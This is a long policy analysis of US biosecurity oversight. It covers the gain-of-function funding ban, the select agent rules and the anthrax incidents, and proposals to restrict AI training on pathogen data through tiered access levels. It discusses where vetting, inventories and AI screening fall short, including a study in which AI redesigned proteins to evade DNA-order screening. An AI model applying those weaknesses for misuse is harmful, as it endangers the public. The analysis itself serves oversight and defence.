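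Agencies keep most details of their reviews private. In December 2024 the health agencies gave the White House a report on the risks they had found in dual-use projects and the measures taken to reduce them, but they did not publish it. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that nothing required them to share such information. CDC officials made the stronger objection that some details are commercially private or sensitive for security. That is a good reason to withhold parts of a proposal, but it hardly applies to the number of projects an agency turned down. GAO recommended publishing the outcomes of reviews and the number of higher-risk projects, and the Department of Health and Human Services neither agreed nor disagreed.

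#### EcoHealth Alliance

The best-known dispute over these rules concerns EcoHealth Alliance, a US non-profit. In 2014 NIH began funding its study of how bat coronaviruses might infect people, and some of the work took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In one experiment, researchers combined parts of different coronaviruses and found that the modified viruses could infect human cells.

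Some critics argue that the 2014 pause should have covered this experiment and that the experiment should later have gone through P3CO review. Others reply that the unmodified virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not made it more transmissible. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH reportedly concluded that neither policy applied. The dispute depends on what counts as an enhancement, and the agency that funded the work decided that question. The departmental panel could not correct a mistaken decision if nobody referred the project to it.

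The case also exposed problems with oversight after the grants were awarded. The health department's inspector general reported in January 2023 that neither NIH nor EcoHealth had monitored the grants effectively. EcoHealth submitted one progress report almost two years late, and NIH could not get the scientific records it wanted from the Wuhan institute. In January 2025 the department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years, but this penalty came years after the work and could not recover the missing records.

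The 24-hour reporting duty in the new policy has the same weakness, because it works only if the people running the experiment tell the grant holder what happened and the agency acts on the report. The policy partly addresses this problem by prohibiting federally funded life sciences research in "countries of concern", and the 2025 order gives China as an example. In other foreign countries, an agency must assess the risk and the institution's ability to provide adequate oversight before funding work that could pose a threat.

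It remains unsettled whether research in Wuhan had any connection to the COVID-19 pandemic. In December 2024 a House subcommittee concluded that the virus probably came from a laboratory or research accident, while its minority members considered both a natural and a laboratory origin plausible. None of the literature GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that definitively resulted from gain-of-function research.

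### Private and computational work

The prohibition is a condition on federal money, so it doesn't directly stop anyone from doing the same work with private money. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, a figure cited by the Congressional Research Service. Most of that research is probably not dangerous in the sense used here, but the estimate shows how much research a rule tied to federal grants can miss.

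The policy treats privately funded work differently depending on who does it. A university that receives federal life sciences money must check all of its life sciences research against the definitions. Once a year, it must also tell its main federal funder about any dangerous or potentially dangerous work that has other funding. The policy strongly encourages the university to stop the dangerous work but does not require it to. A company that receives no federal money doesn't have to report. The government encourages it to adopt similar safeguards and warns that not doing so may affect its chances of future federal funding or contracts. That warning gives a company little reason to comply if it never expects to seek either.

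A funding policy can't by itself cover research without federal funding, though other laws, including the registration rules for select agents, still apply to private laboratories. The 2025 order required OSTP to develop a strategy for such research and to propose legislation if the government lacked the necessary powers. The 2026 policy acknowledges that stopping all such research would require a new statute, and it leaves further options to a working group. The prohibition could move some experiments to private laboratories or other countries, where US officials may know less about them.

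Purely computational research is also generally exempt. Scientists may use federal money to build biological models and design new forms of biological agents on a computer, unless the project involves a foreign entity of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent in a laboratory. OSTP will convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, but the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

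This exemption has a reasonable basis. A computer model can't infect a laboratory worker, and some opponents of gain-of-function experiments recommend modelling as a safer way to study the same questions. But a design can be dangerous without an accident, because someone else could copy it and make the agent in a laboratory that takes no federal money. The policy's definition of harmful consequences includes information hazards, so leaving most computational designs outside the prohibition seems odd. A better rule might exempt ordinary modelling but require review before scientists share a design that would count as dangerous if anyone built it.

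### Would the prohibition make people safer?

Supporters think the older system gave researchers and funders too much discretion. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness office, describes the policy as replacing several complex and subjective standards with a single clear one. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, welcomed the policy as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

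The policy makes responsibility clearer. Under P3CO, a proposal could go unreviewed because a funding agency never referred it. Now the scientist and the university must each put their judgement in writing, and a body outside the funding programme can check it. But the claim to have removed subjectivity is hard to accept. GAO criticised "reasonably anticipated" because people could interpret it differently, and they could do the same with "substantial risk" and "non-trivial likelihood". Detailed guidance with worked examples could help a lot.

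The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but similarly complains that the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is ambiguous. This ambiguity and the high penalty for a violation could discourage scientists from proposing work that the government would have allowed. The critics include people who wanted tighter rules. When the 2025 order came out, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for more oversight because of the pandemic risk, cautiously supported it. Other experts worried that its vague wording would catch low-risk studies (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health).

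The society's other objection is that the country will be less prepared for outbreaks. Virologists who defend gain-of-function work argue that viruses will keep changing, so it is better to learn which changes are dangerous before they appear in nature. This knowledge could help laboratories recognise those changes, as most of the advisory board argued about the bird flu papers, and could also guide the choice of vaccine strains. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, argues in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that ending the funding altogether undermines a primary defence against new diseases.

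The evidence for this benefit is mixed. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed agreed that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one thought the advances were only incremental. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments, including for COVID-19. One sceptic argued that developers respond to threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a dangerous mutation made in a laboratory will ever appear there. GAO chose the experts to give a range of views, so the even split doesn't show how opinion divides among virologists. It does suggest that the case for lost preparedness is strongest for particular kinds of experiment, which the guidance needs to identify.

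Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology proposes spending on safer facilities and training instead of banning research (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). This would reduce accidents and keep useful work going. It would do much less to prevent deliberate misuse of published results, because safer labs and better training don't affect what readers do with a paper.

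It is hard to estimate how much safer either approach would make the country, partly because nobody collects all the relevant data. Laboratories report some accidents to NIH or other agencies, depending on the agent and the source of funding, and do not report others. GAO has repeatedly recommended that one federal entity assess the combined risk from high-containment laboratories, including private ones, but as of December 2025 the government had not acted on that recommendation.

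## The select agent rules on who may hold dangerous pathogens

Unlike the conditions on federal research funding, the select agent rules apply to anyone in the United States who holds a listed pathogen or toxin, including private companies. They also carry enforceable legal penalties. No other overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024).

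Before the anthrax attacks of 2001, a US laboratory could keep anthrax without telling the government, because a 1996 law required laboratories to register only if they sent or received listed agents. On 26 October 2001, a few weeks after the first anthrax letters, Congress made it a crime for certain people to possess select agents. It expanded the offence in June 2002 and added a separate one for smallpox in 2004 (U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*). CDC and the Department of Agriculture have jointly run the resulting scheme, the Federal Select Agent Program, since 2003.

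### How the rules work

eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the current regulations, has 44 entries for agents and toxins that threaten people, including Ebola virus, the plague bacterium and ricin. The Department of Agriculture keeps another list for animal and plant diseases. The rules also cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. This applies only to physical molecules, so a sequence stored on a computer is not a select agent.

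After a 2010 executive order, the government created a top tier, called Tier 1, for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or devastating economic damage. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) set out the extra security for these agents. Tier 1 includes anthrax, smallpox and Ebola, and the government recently added Nipah virus.

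A laboratory must register before holding any listed agent. To register, it names a responsible official, describes the planned work and lists everyone who will have access. The registration certificate covers one site, named agents and stated activities, and lasts at most three years.

Each person on the list then needs a security risk assessment, in which the FBI searches electronic records for anything that makes the applicant a "restricted person" under federal law. Grounds for restriction include a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use and unlawful presence in the country. The government can also refuse someone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of links to terrorism. The regulations define access as the ability to get hold of an agent, so a cleaner or repair worker without clearance needs a constant escort if they could reach one. Approved people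 may not share keycards or passwords. Sharing of credentials was reportedly the weak point in the Mythos leak.

For Tier 1 agents, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability before granting access and continue to assess it afterwards. Staff must report any incident or condition, their own or a colleague's, that could affect safe work. The regulations require procedures for these steps but let the laboratory decide what makes someone unsuitable. Tier 1 agents must also be kept behind at least three physical barriers, and anyone with unescorted access to smallpox virus needs a Top Secret clearance.

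Laboratories keep an inventory of the agents in long-term storage, recording where each one is, who moved it and why. They must audit the relevant stock when a collection moves, when a lead scientist arrives or leaves, or after a theft or loss. They need approval before each transfer of an agent, and the recipient must be registered for that agent. The recipient confirms delivery within two business days and reports any package that is more than 48 hours late.

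Inspectors may arrive without notice. The government can suspend or revoke a registration and impose civil fines. A restricted person who knowingly possesses a select agent faces up to ten years in prison, and anyone who knowingly holds one without registration faces up to five (PolicyRisk's *Possession by Restricted Persons*). The U.S. Code sets the same five-year maximum for knowingly supplying an agent to an unregistered person. In 2018, however, a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a ricin case because the statute referred to the wrong part of the regulations. The House Judiciary Committee's *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019) recommended correcting the reference, and Congress did so that year.

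### What the annual figures show

The Federal Select Agent Program published its latest annual report in September 2025, with data for 2024. At the end of that year 230 organisations were registered, 119 of them for Tier 1 agents. Universities made up 36% of the total and state or local government laboratories 29%. The total excludes any holders the government doesn't know about. It also depends on which agents are on the list. In January 2025 the government removed five, including three species of *Brucella* (Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*). Those three had been the agents most often registered with CDC, so the number of registered laboratories could fall even if none of them gave up its samples.

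The programme had approved 8,902 people for access. During 2024 it granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people. Of those 18, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one had a formal finding of mental incapacity. Four appealed and lost. The check does exclude people whom the law bars, though they are fewer than one applicant in 200. It is much harder to say whether it has ever stopped an attack. Some dangerous people may never apply because they expect to fail, and others may have clean records.

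Officials carried out 196 inspections. They did not suspend or revoke any registrations, but they referred one laboratory for possible fines over its inventory and records. The programme infers from the small number of problems that most laboratories comply. That is probably true, though inspectors see a laboratory for only a few days and rely heavily on its own paperwork.

Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses in 2024. One laboratory later recovered its missing material. The other eight cases were record-keeping errors, such as using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. In 2018 there were no thefts and eight losses, none of which the FBI linked to crime (Judicial Watch's *Records Reveal Safety Lapses, Violations at US Labs*). These reports are reassuring about the theft of whole vials, but they are weaker evidence about theft in general, because bacteria and viruses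 multiply. Someone could take a trace of a culture, grow it elsewhere and leave every vial in place. Toxins don't multiply, so the regulations can require laboratories to track them by weight or volume.

A "release" includes any exposure of a worker, such as a needlestick or a spill outside a safety cabinet. None of the 273 reported releases caused illness or spread beyond a laboratory. Registered laboratories reported 83 of them, and unregistered laboratories reported the other 190. The unregistered ones are often hospital or diagnostic laboratories, where staff handle a patient's sample before anyone knows what is in it. Of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment after a release, 876 worked in unregistered laboratories. Most of the recorded exposure therefore happened to people the programme had never vetted and could not sensibly have vetted.

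### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010 and concluded, in its *Amerithrax Investigative Summary*, that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

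The scientific case centred on a flask of spores in Ivins's care. Spores from the letters contained several rare genetic variants, and investigators looked for four of them in more than 1,000 samples from laboratories that held the same strain. Eight samples had all four, and the investigators traced all eight to the flask.

In 2011 a National Academies committee found this link weaker than the Justice Department had suggested. The results were consistent with the spores having come from the flask, but the committee thought investigators had not properly explored whether the same variants could have arisen independently. It concluded that the science alone could not establish their source. The committee did not assess the rest of the FBI's case, such as Ivins's unusual late hours in the laboratory before the mailings, and took no position on his guilt.

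If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker was an insider who had legitimate reasons to work with anthrax, at a time when the law required neither registration of stocks nor a check on the people using them. Today's records check might not have stopped him. He kept his access until late 2007, more than four years after the new rules began, so he must have passed it. The suitability review would probably have had a better chance. In 2011, a panel of psychiatrists and other experts reported that his medical records contained enough to disqualify him, if anyone responsible for access had looked. But such reviews depend on candour, and scientists who fear losing their jobs may avoid treatment or keep quiet about a colleague.

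An inventory would probably not have caught the theft either. The committee noted that the spores in the letters could not have come straight from the flask, and that someone would have had to grow more from a sample of its contents.

### The live anthrax shipments

In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland discovered live anthrax in a sample that was supposed to be dead. The sample had come from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that irradiated anthrax spores and supplied them for research and for testing detection equipment. The Defense Department's investigation found that Dugway had been sending out anthrax that was not fully killed for about a decade. The department traced suspect material to nearly 200 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries, including those that had received it second-hand. Nobody fell ill, although about 30 people took preventive treatment.

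Dugway shipped live anthrax by mistake. The regulations exclude dead agents, so once staff classified a batch as dead, the rules on transfers and cleared recipients no longer applied to it, and couriers delivered it to laboratories that had no registration and no reason to take special precautions. The test for surviving spores had failed. More than half the supposedly dead batches in Dugway's stock turned out to contain live spores. The Defense Department's review blamed weak testing and a lack of agreed scientific standards for killing anthrax and checking the result.

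The government tightened the rules on inactivated samples in January 2017. A laboratory must now test for survivors and have data showing that its method of killing an agent works. The lead scientist signs a certificate, which must accompany the material whenever it moves. If the method fails and the laboratory can't work out why, or if the failure is discovered after the material has left, the laboratory must tell the government immediately. This change seems sensible because it creates a signed record of the decision that a sample is harmless, though that decision still relies on the test being good enough to detect survivors.

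### The forgotten smallpox vials

The smallpox vials found in Bethesda in 2014 were missed at an earlier stage, because nobody seems to have known about them when laboratories had to declare their stocks in 2003. The scientist who stored them had presumably left long before the rules existed. They were in a laboratory on NIH's campus that the Food and Drug Administration had taken over in 1972, among 327 vials of various biological materials. NIH then searched its other laboratories and found forgotten samples of several more select agents, including ricin and the bacterium that causes plague.

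Unregistered facilities have discovered select agents at least 100 times since 2003, according to a September 2026 government notice described in Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026). Some samples belonged to staff who had left, and others had outdated names on their labels. The true number of forgotten samples must be higher, because the count includes only those that someone found, recognised and reported.

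The notice proposes a dedicated form for reporting such discoveries, instead of the one designed for thefts, losses and releases, and an explicit duty to report them immediately. The government had already proposed a reporting requirement in January 2024 (Federal Register (2024)), almost ten years after the Bethesda find. The form will help officials understand how samples get lost, but it won't make anyone look for them. Someone has to check old freezers box by box, which is dull and easy to postpone. Laboratories also have a reason not to search thoroughly, because they may uncover their own violations. Clear protection for people who promptly report an honest discovery would probably do more good than the form.

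### The cost to research

The 2010 executive order recognised that security could get in the way of useful science and told agencies to minimise the harm to legitimate work (CustomsMobile reproduces the text). Paperwork is the easiest part of that harm to measure. The September 2026 notice estimates it at 8,919 hours a year across the whole programme, or about 39 hours for each registered laboratory, which is not a heavy burden. But this figure leaves out guards, alarms and building work, as well as projects that the rules deter scientists from starting. Registration can also be slow. One application approved in 2024 had been pending since 2019, although the published figures don't show whether the government or the applicant caused the delay.

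The best-known attempt to measure the rules' wider effect is *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, a 2010 study by Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues. They examined papers on anthrax and Ebola published before and after the rules changed, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that is not a select agent, as a comparison. They counted papers, authors and newcomers to each field, and mapped which institutions wrote papers together.

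After 2002, the number of papers and authors grew, and institutions collaborated more. Work did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper laboratories, as some people had feared it would. Collaboration with foreign scientists increased for Ebola but decreased for anthrax research that didn't require live, virulent bacteria. Authors also left the select agent fields faster than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*.

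The most striking result was that each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in research funding as before. The rules may not explain all of this increase, because the anthrax letters also led to a large rise in biodefence funding. Some of that money presumably went on new laboratories and vaccine development, which produce few papers at first, and a sudden increase in funding often produces less per dollar anyway. *Klebsiella* research is a poor comparison here because it had no similar increase in funding. The study provides good evidence that select agent research became less efficient, but it doesn't show how much of the change was due to the rules.

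When the Department of Agriculture's animal and plant health agency (APHIS) removed the five agents from the list, it acknowledged that the regulations limit the amount and types of research into treatments and other countermeasures. For an agent that would make a poor weapon but causes a common natural disease, the harm from lost research can easily outweigh the security benefit.

### Outsiders, insiders and mistakes

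The rules are probably most effective against outsiders. Someone with no scientific career and a serious criminal record can't easily get a job with access to Tier 1 agents, order a sample by post or break in unnoticed. But many listed agents also occur in nature, where the regulations don't apply until somebody collects them, and laboratories abroad are outside US control. Securing stocks is therefore most useful for smallpox, which no longer exists in the wild.

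The records check is weak against insiders because it looks for past problems in a person's life. Observant colleagues are more likely to notice trouble, but they need to trust managers to act fairly on what they report. Requiring two people to be present for all work with Tier 1 agents would make it harder to grow or remove material in secret. The regulations do not generally require this, and it would take a lot of staff time, but it would address the weakness that the anthrax case exposed much more directly than another vial count.

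Vetting does very little to prevent mistakes. The staff at Dugway could all have had clean records and still shipped live anthrax. Inventories help more, because an audit can reveal a missing vial or an unexplained extra one, but only in a known collection. Catching other errors requires independent tests of material before it leaves the controlled system and regular searches of places thought to contain nothing dangerous.

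## Controlled access to pathogen data

The select agent rules control physical samples, and the 2026 policy on gain-of-function research exempts most purely computational work. Neither restricts who may download the results of an experiment on a dangerous virus. This gap matters more now that developers can use such results to train AI models that predict how a mutation will change a virus, or that design new genetic sequences.

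*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) called on governments and research funders to restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. It built on a statement that followed a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where scientists discussed the risks of genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers endorsed the statement's general call for controls on data that could help AI contribute to bioweapons. A longer paper by an overlapping group, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), later set out a detailed scheme that divides data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), from BDL-0, which anyone could use, to BDL-4.

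### Why data became a control point

Developers typically train biological AI models to predict hidden parts of DNA or protein sequences. After a huge number of examples, a model can estimate how natural a sequence looks, which often indicates whether a mutation will damage a protein. A model trained on few viral sequences should make much worse predictions about viruses.

Plain sequences are abundant. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, the senior author of both papers, said in *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, that one public US repository holds more than 40 petabytes of them. But a sequence shows only what exists in nature. To learn what part of a virus does, scientists must change it and measure the result, for example by checking whether antibodies still recognise it. Few places produce these "functional" data, because the work requires a laboratory, skilled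 staff and a lot of money. Computing power and code are much easier to get, so functional data are a plausible place to apply controls.

Controlling data could also interfere less with how biologists work than restricting models would. Academic groups usually publish their models so that others can modify them, and Pannu thinks this habit would make restricting models very hard. If the most dangerous data were unavailable to the public, developers could release many models with less worry about what others might add to them.

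Each developer currently decides for itself what to restrict. The web server for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, refuses requests about certain viral proteins, according to *Protein Set Transformer*. The developers of the model in that paper trained it on viruses and judged the risk low, partly because only 0.2% of those viruses infect humans. Their judgment may well be right, but no one outside the team had to approve it. Pannu said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers have no expert-backed guidance and have to guess which data to leave out.

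### Leaving viruses out of training

Evo 2, a model trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from across all domains of life, is the largest test of leaving data out of training. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the model predicted these viruses' genomes poorly. Its scores also did not correlate with the measured effects of mutations in proteins from viruses that infect people. But it was competitive with the leading models of its type on bacterial and human proteins.

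Evo 2 was still trained on viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers later used it and other AI models to design complete genomes for such viruses, and some of the genomes worked in the laboratory (Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*). The exclusion therefore left a potentially useful ability intact. It is harder to tell how much ability the exclusion removed, because the developers did not train a version of Evo 2 that included the missing viruses.

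EvolutionaryScale, an AI company, compared two versions of its protein model ESM3: one trained on all its data, and a public one trained without millions of viral sequences, including some from select agents. The public version remained useful for most purposes but was worse at tasks such as predicting how mutations affect a virus. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale acknowledged that the exclusion made the model less valuable to the many people who use such models to study viruses or develop vaccines. He said the company would keep considering whether to include such sequences in future models.

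In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues ran the most systematic test of data filtering. They trained matched protein models with and without viral proteins, at five sizes up to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). At every size, the models trained without viral proteins were worse at filling in hidden parts of viral proteins, and the gap was wider for larger models. Filtering hardly changed performance on other proteins.

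The researchers also tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest model size to the largest, models trained without viral proteins improved almost exactly as much as unfiltered models on non-viral proteins. On viral proteins, they improved only about 36% as much, with a wide margin of error (13% to 60%).

In the second-largest model, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans took out 0.11% of the training entries, while removing all viral proteins and their close relatives took out 4.8%. The narrower exclusion still caused nearly two-thirds as much loss in performance. The loss was mostly limited to the removed virus families, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict only a small amount of data. But retroviruses accounted for most of it, and for some other families the predictions about mutations barely got worse.

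Later training on the excluded kind of data largely restored the lost abilities. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that leaving data out is not a strong safeguard on its own, and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary. They caution that their tests measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by a National Academies expert committee, is more sceptical about data restrictions. It argues that nobody can remove in advance the data points that would allow a dangerous prediction without also losing related useful ones. Developers would therefore have to exclude large amounts of data, which would be impractical and would probably hinder research.

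The newer results address part of this objection, since removing viruses from the training data did little damage to performance outside virology. But the committee's example was about predictions within virology, such as whether a change makes a virus more harmful and whether a virus used to deliver a vaccine is safe. A model trained without data on the relevant viruses will probably be bad at both. This is a good argument for giving approved researchers access to sensitive data instead of excluding it from every model.

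### The five levels

Bloomfield and colleagues assign data to a level according to what an AI model could learn from it. They modeled the level names on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for physical work, but the levels in the two systems do not correspond.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who could use them |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | The general patterns of viruses that infect eukaryotes, from their genomes or protein structures | Registered users |
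| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics jump to humans, infect new hosts, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with an accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants from families with human pandemic potential more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural forms | Users screened in advance |

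Data about one virus could fall into several levels. The genome of an ordinary human virus might be BDL-1, while measurements of how its natural variants respond to a drug might be BDL-3. If the virus belongs to a family that could cause a pandemic, results showing that an altered form evades immunity better than any known natural form could be BDL-4.

Each level adds security measures to those of the level below. At BDL-1, the data provider would keep logs, limit how much each user can download, and look for unusual behaviour, such as a surge in downloads shortly before someone leaves a job. BDL-2 adds physical security keys and hidden marks that help trace a leaked file. At BDL-3, users would work in a secure research environment, and the provider could plant decoy data that no legitimate project should need and check that a user's typing matches their usual pattern. BDL-4 adds facial recognition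 and a fuller record of where the data came from.

Some of these tools are not ready. Hidden marks may not survive editing, and a badly designed decoy could end up in legitimate research. Bloomfield and colleagues also want hardware that hides sensitive data even from system administrators, but they acknowledge that keeping data hidden throughout a research project may be impossible. Simpler measures, such as named accounts and access logs, look more useful for now. Even these would be a big change, because most pathogen data can currently be downloaded anonymously.

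The rules would cover only newly created data. Pannu thinks removing existing data from the internet would be impossible. The exemption leaves a lot of sensitive material available, but this matters less if most of the important data do not exist yet. Pannu expects a surge of new datasets from large investors, including the US government's Genesis Mission, which aims to train AI on scientific data.

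#### How much data would this restrict?

An interviewer suggested that about 99% of biological data would stay at BDL-0, leaving about 1% under some kind of control. Pannu called this "a pretty good guess" and added that nobody tracks these datasets well enough to give real numbers. Pannu also guessed that BDL-3 and BDL-4 would affect a few dozen laboratories or fewer, but had little information about private ones.

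Even if the 1% figure is accurate, it is a poor measure of the burden on researchers. Most biological data have nothing to do with viruses, so the scheme could restrict much of the data a virologist uses while restricting only a tiny share of all biological data. BDL-1 alone covers new sequences from any virus that infects an animal or plant. Its registration requirement is light, but it would apply to crop scientists and vets as well as people who work on pandemic threats.

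The evidence also supports the lower levels better than the upper ones. The experiments with Evo 2, ESM3 and the matched protein models all removed plain sequences, which belong in BDL-1 and are mostly public already. The strictest levels assume that models learn much more about danger from functional data than from sequences. This is plausible, because it is hard to predict from a virus's genes alone how it will behave in a whole body. But Bloomfield and colleagues note that several models already predict some viral traits from sequences alone, and that the scheme would need revising if sequences prove to be enough. Researchers should run the same kind of experiment with functional data before governments spend heavily on protecting them.

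### Secure research environments

A secure research environment, which Bloomfield and colleagues call a trusted research environment, lets approved scientists analyse data without downloading it. They submit code, which runs on isolated machines, and receive only results that have passed a check. With an ordinary database, the provider loses control of a file once a scientist downloads it. OpenSAFELY, a platform in England, already lets health researchers analyse patient records in a secure environment without seeing the records themselves.

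AI training makes the final check much harder. A reviewer can see that a table of averages reveals nothing sensitive, but cannot do the same with a model's weights, which may contain memorised data as well as the dangerous ability itself. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore not let anyone export the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data. Other models could be exported after safety tests, and managed access could then control who uses them. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares managed access to biological AI tools with the data levels.

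The US All of Us programme, which holds health and genetic data from volunteers, already has a similar rule. Researchers may build a model inside its online workspace but may not take it out. Their institution must sign a contract, and they must complete training, pass an exam and publish a description of each project. By December 2024, 1,038 institutions had signed. This shows that a secure environment can serve a large scientific community, though the programme was designed to protect volunteers' privacy, and few of its users need to train very large models.

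Large-scale training would require expensive computers inside the secure area. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply, with user fees covering some of the running costs. Pannu would prefer universities or large research collaborations to run the environments to government standards, because many scientists have been unhappy with government-built systems. That approach may produce better software, but every additional environment is another place to secure and inspect, so a few large ones seem safer than one at every university that studies viruses.

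Judd (2026) complains in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* that US biological data sit in separate systems that do not work well together. A shared environment with consistent formats could also save researchers a lot of time. But other scientists would have to work inside it to check a published result or build on a model, and a scientist in a poorer country might struggle to get access at all.

### Who would decide

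Bloomfield and colleagues propose an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics. It would write rules for everyone who produces pathogen data in the United States, including private companies. The lead scientist on a project would classify the data before collecting them, and an institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. The board itself would review the most worrying experiments. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

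These details address complaints about how access to human genetic data is controlled. The NIH committees that review requests can take months to decide, and some scientists have found their decisions arbitrary and almost impossible to appeal. The committee for one major NIH database consisted entirely of federal employees and reviewed every request separately, even when two came from the same person. The All of Us program relies mainly on a user's credentials, which is quicker but provides less control over what each person does with the data. The proposed levels use both approaches. BDL-2 would require users to be accredited, and BDL-3 would require approval for each purpose.

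Like GAO, Bloomfield and colleagues criticise the phrase "reasonably anticipated" in earlier US policies, but their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all use it. They want the board to replace it with specific virus families, data types and quantities. Until it does, the scheme has the same problem as the gain-of-function policy, and it also relies on scientists to make the first judgement about their own work.

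### Restrictions already in use

GISAID, an international database of virus sequences, already operates something like BDL-1. It opened in 2008 for influenza, partly because countries such as Indonesia objected to others using their data without giving them credit or benefits, and it became the main database for sequences of the COVID-19 virus. Users register under their own names and agree to credit the laboratories that supplied the data, to try to work with them, and not to share the data with anyone outside the system.

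These rules protect the scientists who contribute data and are not intended to keep out someone planning an attack. They do show that a very large number of people will register to use pathogen sequences, and what can go wrong when the organisation that runs a database also decides disputes about access. Chinese scientists had uploaded data from the Wuhan market linked to early COVID-19 cases, and an international team analysed it in March 2023. GISAID accused the researchers of breaking its terms, which they denied, and suspended their accounts. Other scientists have complained of losing access without a clear explanation.

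Scientists who need a database every day may hesitate to criticise it for fear of being suspended. The independent appeals that Bloomfield and colleagues propose would address this, provided that users could keep their access during disputes that did not concern security.

A study of how DNA companies screen orders is an example of stricter control. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft, with the DNA company Twist Bioscience and others, found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening systems no longer recognised them. DNA companies needed the details to improve their systems, but the same details could help someone avoid detection.

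When *Science* published the study in October 2025, the authors left out the most sensitive data and code and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. IBBIS holds the material in tiers by hazard level. Applicants state their identity, employer and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved users sign an agreement that can include a duty of confidentiality. The arrangement also allows material to be declassified later and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

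This is very close to what the US advisory board wanted for the bird flu papers in 2012, when no organisation was ready to distribute the missing details. The DNA study was an easier case because the people who most needed the data were a fairly small group of screening specialists. Its researchers also planned the release themselves before publication, instead of responding to a government request after other scientists had read the full paper.

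Agreeing on what to withhold was still difficult. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience told the National Academies workshop that reviewers' opinions varied widely with their tolerance of risk. The most cautious reviewers had the most influence, because the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. This process tends to restrict too much. Agreed categories such as the data levels could help, because a reviewer would have to explain why a dataset belonged in a particular one.

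### The COVID-19 test

A new disease outbreak is the hardest test for the scheme, because scientists everywhere suddenly need data about a dangerous virus. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the University of Virginia, applies the levels to early 2020. A scientist in China shared the first genome openly on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were already using the results to choose vaccine designs before WHO declared a pandemic in March. The post suggests that many of these studies would have counted as BDL-3 or even BDL-4.

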